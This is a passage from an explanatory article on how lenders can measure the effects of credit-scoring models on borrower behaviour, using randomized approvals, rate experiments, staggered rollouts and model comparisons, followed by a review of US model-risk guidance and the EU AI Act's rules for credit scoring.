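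The index also misses the outcome effect if higher installments push people into default while applicants' scores stay the same. The usual alert levels don't adjust for sample size either. Chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09 with ten bands and 100 new loans a month, but about 0.0002 with three bands and 10,000 applicants, so the shift to 0.015 in the latter case is not due to chance.

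### Approving some refused applicants

Random approvals show how well a model predicts for people the lender would normally refuse, as the trial in Spain did. Suppose the three-group lender approves 5 percent of its 3,000 refused applicants by lot. That gives it 150 loans, and if 20 percent of them default, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 150) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4 percentage points either way. The true default rate for the refused group is then probably between 13.6 and 26.4 percent.

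This lender earns $150 on a repaid loan and loses $1,000 on a default. It expects to lose $30,000 on 30 defaults and earn $18,000 on the other 120 loans, so the experiment costs $12,000, or $80 a loan.

The sample is barely large enough to inform the decision. The lender breaks even at a default rate of 13 percent, just below the bottom of the range. With one fewer default, the range would include 13 percent, and even if the true rate is 20 percent, a sample of this size will give a range that includes 13 percent nearly half the time. Four times as many loans would halve the margin of error, to 3.2 points, and cost $48,000. That could still be worth the money, because if only 10 percent of the refused group would default, the lender is giving up about $105,000 by refusing all 3,000 of them.

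Because the lender chose the 150 at random, it can also compare their later credit records with those of the 2,850 people it refused, to see whether a loan helps or hurts people's ability to repay their other debts. The estimate is imprecise, however. If a quarter of the refused people fall behind on some other debt, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 7 percentage points.

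A lender that approves some applicants below the cut-off at random can reduce the cost by making their loans smaller, as lenders in Nairobi do with doubtful applicants, but people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one. It can also approve more people just below the cut-off and fewer far below it. An approved applicant who had a 1 percent chance of approval then counts as 100 people in the analysis, so a single default can change the estimate a lot.

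The main ethical objection is that the lender expects one in five of these borrowers to default, and a default can stay on their records for years. Excluding people who clearly cannot afford the payments reduces the harm, but then the experiment provides no evidence about them. The law may require lenders to exclude them anyway. US card issuers and mortgage lenders must consider whether a borrower can afford the payments, and EU consumer credit law allows a loan only if the lender's assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. A lender may therefore be able to ignore the score, but not the applicant's income. The method suits small unsecured loans better than mortgages.

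### Randomizing interest rates or credit limits

A lender can isolate the effect of the interest rate on loan outcomes by lowering the rate for a random half of its borrowers after they have accepted a higher one, as in the South African experiment.

A lender needs more borrowers to detect a smaller difference in default rates. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 12 and 15 percent, it needs about 2,000 borrowers in each group. For rates of 8 and 9 percent, it needs about 12,000 in each group.

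An experiment that cuts interest rates can cost the lender far more than random approvals. Nadia's $5,000 loan costs her $196 a month at 24 percent interest and $166 at 12 percent. Over three years, the lower rate would cost the lender about $1,080. For 2,000 borrowers like her, that is up to $2.2 million, less whatever the lender saves on defaults. If halving the rate cut also halved its effect, the total cost would double, because the lender would need four times as many borrowers at half the cost each.

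An experiment that randomly raises credit limits also lowers the utilization on borrowers' credit records, and other lenders may react to that. If they do, the experiment measures the combined effect of the extra credit and the better-looking record, rather than the effect of the extra credit alone.

A surprise rate cut is easy to defend, since nobody pays more than they agreed to. Randomly charging people more than their usual rate is much harder to justify, especially if the lender suspects that higher rates cause default. Random increases in credit limits can also do harm, because some people will borrow more than they can repay.

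### Introducing a model in stages

A staggered rollout introduces the new model at some branches or in some regions before others. The branches still using the old model provide R₂(φ), the missing number in the equation. Suppose default rises from 8 to 11 percent where the lender uses the new model and from 8 to 10 percent elsewhere. Outside changes then account for about 2 points of the 3-point rise, and the new model for about 1. That 1 point combines the model's effects on who borrows, how they repay and what data they submit, and this comparison can't separate them.

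The lender should choose the order at random. Genesis, a Guatemalan lender, did not do this when it connected its branches to a credit bureau.

A staggered rollout costs little beyond delay. The lender does not have to wait for loans to age before it finishes, since it can compare loans made in the same months and follow both sets afterward. But it needs many branches. Borrowers at the same branch share a local economy, so they provide less information than the same number of people from different places. The usual correction divides the number of borrowers by

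1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of borrowers per branch and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two borrowers at the same branch. With 40 branches, 200 borrowers at each and a ρ of only 0.01, a sample of 8,000 is worth about 2,700 unrelated borrowers. To detect the 1-point effect reliably, the lender would need nearly 15,000 unrelated borrowers in each group.

During the rollout, two people with identical records can get different decisions because they live in different towns. This could create a fair-lending problem if the towns differ in ethnic makeup. The lender can reduce that risk by balancing the ethnic makeup of the areas served by the two sets of branches before drawing lots.

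### Scoring people without acting on the score

A lender can also score a random group of borrowers, record the scores and then charge everyone in the group the same rate. This isolates the effect of pricing by score and shows how well the score predicts when it doesn't influence the price.

The table uses invented default rates, with 1,000 borrowers in each band.

| Score band | Rate set by score | Default | Same rate for all | Default |
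|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 12% | 3% | 18% | 4% |
| Medium risk | 18% | 8% | 18% | 8% |
| High risk | 30% | 19% | 18% | 14% |
| All borrowers | | 10.0% | | 8.7% |

The AUC is 0.70 when the lender prices by score and 0.64 when it charges everyone the same. A lender that judged its policy by AUC would prefer to price by score, although this causes 40 more defaults among 3,000 borrowers. The prices account for 6 points of the 16-point gap in default rates between the high-risk and low-risk bands.

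These figures assume that the same people accept both kinds of offer, but some low-risk people would turn down a loan at 18 percent. The lender can keep the two groups comparable by offering everyone the higher of their two possible rates, then lowering it for a random half of those who accept. The results then apply only to people willing to borrow at the higher rate.

If the lender charges everyone in the experimental group the same rate, it gives up interest from the riskiest borrowers and may lose some of the safest. A single rate is familiar and easier to explain than randomly assigned rates, but safe borrowers in the group still pay more than they would outside it. Keeping the group small and replacing its members regularly limits how much extra any one person pays.

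### Testing two models side by side

The easiest way to compare a rival model with the current one is to run the rival in the background. Both models score every applicant, but only the current one affects decisions. This gives J(φ, θ), the rival's error on borrowers already influenced by the current model's decisions, so the comparison favors the current model whenever the lender's prices help make that model's predictions come true.

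Splitting applicants at random between the models is better, because each model then affects its own borrowers. But the comparison can still be misleading if one model's decisions influence people assigned to the other. Suppose applicants can get one quote through a website and another through a broker, and the lender randomly assigns a model to each quote separately. If the new model offers safe borrowers lower rates, those with a quote from each model will take the new model's, leaving the old model with fewer safe borrowers.

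| Share of quotes from the new model | Default on old-model loans | Default on new-model loans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | |
| Half | 9% | 7% |
| All | | 8% |

The new model looks 2 points better in the region with an even split, but the regions that use a single model show that switching completely would change nothing.

Assigning each person to one model for every application would fix the problem in this example, but not the problem of shared credit records. If the new model leads the lender to raise Marcus's card limit, his utilization falls in the bureau's data. When the bureau refits its score on everyone's records, the new weights also apply to people assigned to the old model.

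A small test can also understate how much borrowers will react. If the lender scores only one applicant in twenty with a model that rewards frequent phone calls, few people will discover the rule, and nobody will have much reason to publish advice about it. Once the lender uses the model for everyone, such advice will spread.

Loan officers who review borderline cases may behave differently during a test too. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) analyzes this problem for judges who receive risk scores when deciding whether to detain people before trial. In an experiment in Wisconsin, one judge saw the score only for even-numbered cases. The standard analysis assumes that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect the next, but a judge who wants to be consistent might ignore a score that appears only half the time.

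In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge follows the recommendations only if more than a certain share of past cases came with a score. If that share is 60 percent, a test that provides scores in half the cases will find almost no effect, even though the judge would follow every recommendation if all cases had scores. In their other models, judges respond less after seeing many high-risk warnings or many mistakes. Raji and Liu illustrate the problem with simulations based on the Wisconsin data, so the size of any such effect among loan officers is unknown.

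Economists already use a two-level design to measure spillovers, in which a new model affects borrowers still scored by the old one. The lender first randomly assigns each region a share of borrowers to be scored by the new model, such as 0, 50 or 100 percent, and then randomly selects the borrowers who make up that share. Comparing old-model borrowers across regions, as in the table, shows how much the new model affects them. As in a staggered rollout, the number of regions, not the number of borrowers, limits the precision.

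### Learning from past predictions

A lender can sometimes estimate the effect of its predictions without a new experiment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose a method called "predicting from predictions", in which a second model predicts default from the borrower's data and the prediction on which the lender acted. To forecast what would happen under a new scoring model, the lender puts the new model's predictions into this second model.

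The method works only if similar people received different predictions in the past because of randomness, score bands or quirks of an overly complex earlier model.

A randomized experiment gives the clearest evidence of how predictions affect defaults. Suppose a lender randomly adds 2 percentage points to some borrowers' predicted risk and subtracts 2 from others', then prices the loans accordingly. If 10.5 percent of the first group default and 8.5 percent of the second, the 4-point difference in predicted risk has caused a 2-point difference in the default rate, so the effect, α, is 0.5. The lender would need about 3,400 borrowers in each group to detect such a difference reliably.

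Comparing borrowers on either side of a score-band boundary costs nothing extra, but it shows the effect only for people near that boundary, and something else may change at the same score. For example, US mortgage lenders checked applicants more carefully on one side of 620 than on the other.

A lender can use the same idea as a check after changing models. Suppose a model fitted on old loans predicts 10 percent default for each of two equally large groups. The lender's new pricing model rates one group 4 points riskier than the old one did and the other 4 points safer. With an α of 0.5, the groups' actual default rates will be 12 and 8 percent. The overall rate is still 10 percent, and the fitted model's average squared error is 0.09, the same as if both groups had defaulted at 10 percent. The lender would not notice the errors from either figure, but could find them by sorting borrowers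 by how much the new pricing model changed their predicted risk. A recession would more likely raise default in both groups.

A lender stops getting this evidence if its refits settle on a stable model, because predictions then stop changing. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* suggests making small deliberate changes to the deployed model and measuring how the data distribution shifts. The study uses this estimate to calculate how much uncertainty each refit passes on to the next. A lender could, for instance, vary its cut-off slightly from place to place. The results would describe the response to small changes only, and applicants might react quite differently to a large one.

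All these methods depend on records that lenders may not keep. The lender needs to store the prediction it acted on, the model version, the price and limit, and any random draw, and it should also record when staff override the score. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that a lender can still treat acceptance as depending only on recorded data after several changes of model, if it has documented every change and knows its policy completely.

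### US banking guidance

As of late 2026, US banking agencies let banks set their own performance thresholds and decide how often to report, depending on the model's importance and the data available. The April 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and two other agencies covers back-testing and continued monitoring after launch, but it doesn't specify a stability index, alert level or fixed schedule.

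The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for not following it, but the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance does not mention random approvals or any other experiment on borrowers.

The guidance covers machine-learning models other than generative and agentic AI. Its definition of a model excludes rule-based processes with no statistical theory behind them. A bank might therefore validate its credit score carefully but treat the cut-off as a separate business rule, even though the cut-off determines who borrows and whose repayment the bank sees.

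A bank that buys a score from a bureau should still monitor the score and compare it with outcomes, even if the vendor keeps the formula secret. The guidance also covers the combined risk from models that interact or rely on the same data, which could include a bank's loan product changing the inputs to its credit card model. A bank would find it much harder to assess the effect of another lender's model in this way.

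More guidance may follow. The OCC, which supervises national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to request information on model risk, particularly banks' use of AI. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk in that bulletin. In 2025, it had already clarified that small community banks do not have to validate their models every year.

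### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists scores for consumer loans and mortgages as examples. A credit agency's system is high-risk even if another company makes the lending decision.

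The Commission's examples of closely related systems that are not high-risk include a system used solely to watch for signs of default after a loan has been made, and a simulation of how customers would respond to different prices, if it is separate from the credit assessment. A lender's model of how interest rates affect who accepts a loan could therefore not be covered by the high-risk rules, although it deals directly with a performative effect.

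The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their use, and developers must declare the accuracy measures in the instructions. It also requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after launch.

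That wording may leave out much of the problem. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a paper on the same article, counts any influence of a model's outputs on its data distribution as a feedback loop.

A model with fixed weights does not learn in use, but it can still change who borrows, whether they repay and what their credit records contain. It is unclear whether refitting a model once a year counts as continuing to learn. Article 15 separately requires systems to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise when they interact with people, but a default caused by a loan's high price is not obviously any of these.

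Few of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main requirements for credit-scoring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The amendment does not specify whether refitting a model on new loans counts as a significant change, so some lenders may have a reason to keep an old design.

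Providers of high-risk systems will also need a plan for monitoring them after launch, as part of their technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, which providers need not use. The Act calls for monitoring to include interactions with other AI systems where relevant, which could cover a bureau score that many lenders share. The Act does not require a comparison group, so a provider could comply using charts that cannot separate the model's effects from those of a recession.

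The July amendment also makes it easier to check for bias. In exceptional cases and with safeguards, companies may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct it. The new provision permits these checks but does not require them. For lenders that use a high-risk system built by someone else, it specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

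Under the EU AI Act, a provider that wants to test a credit-scoring system on real applicants before launch must follow a testing plan and generally needs the applicants' informed consent. The test can last up to six months, with a possible extension of six more, so most loans made during it would still be well short of a two-year default window when the test ended.
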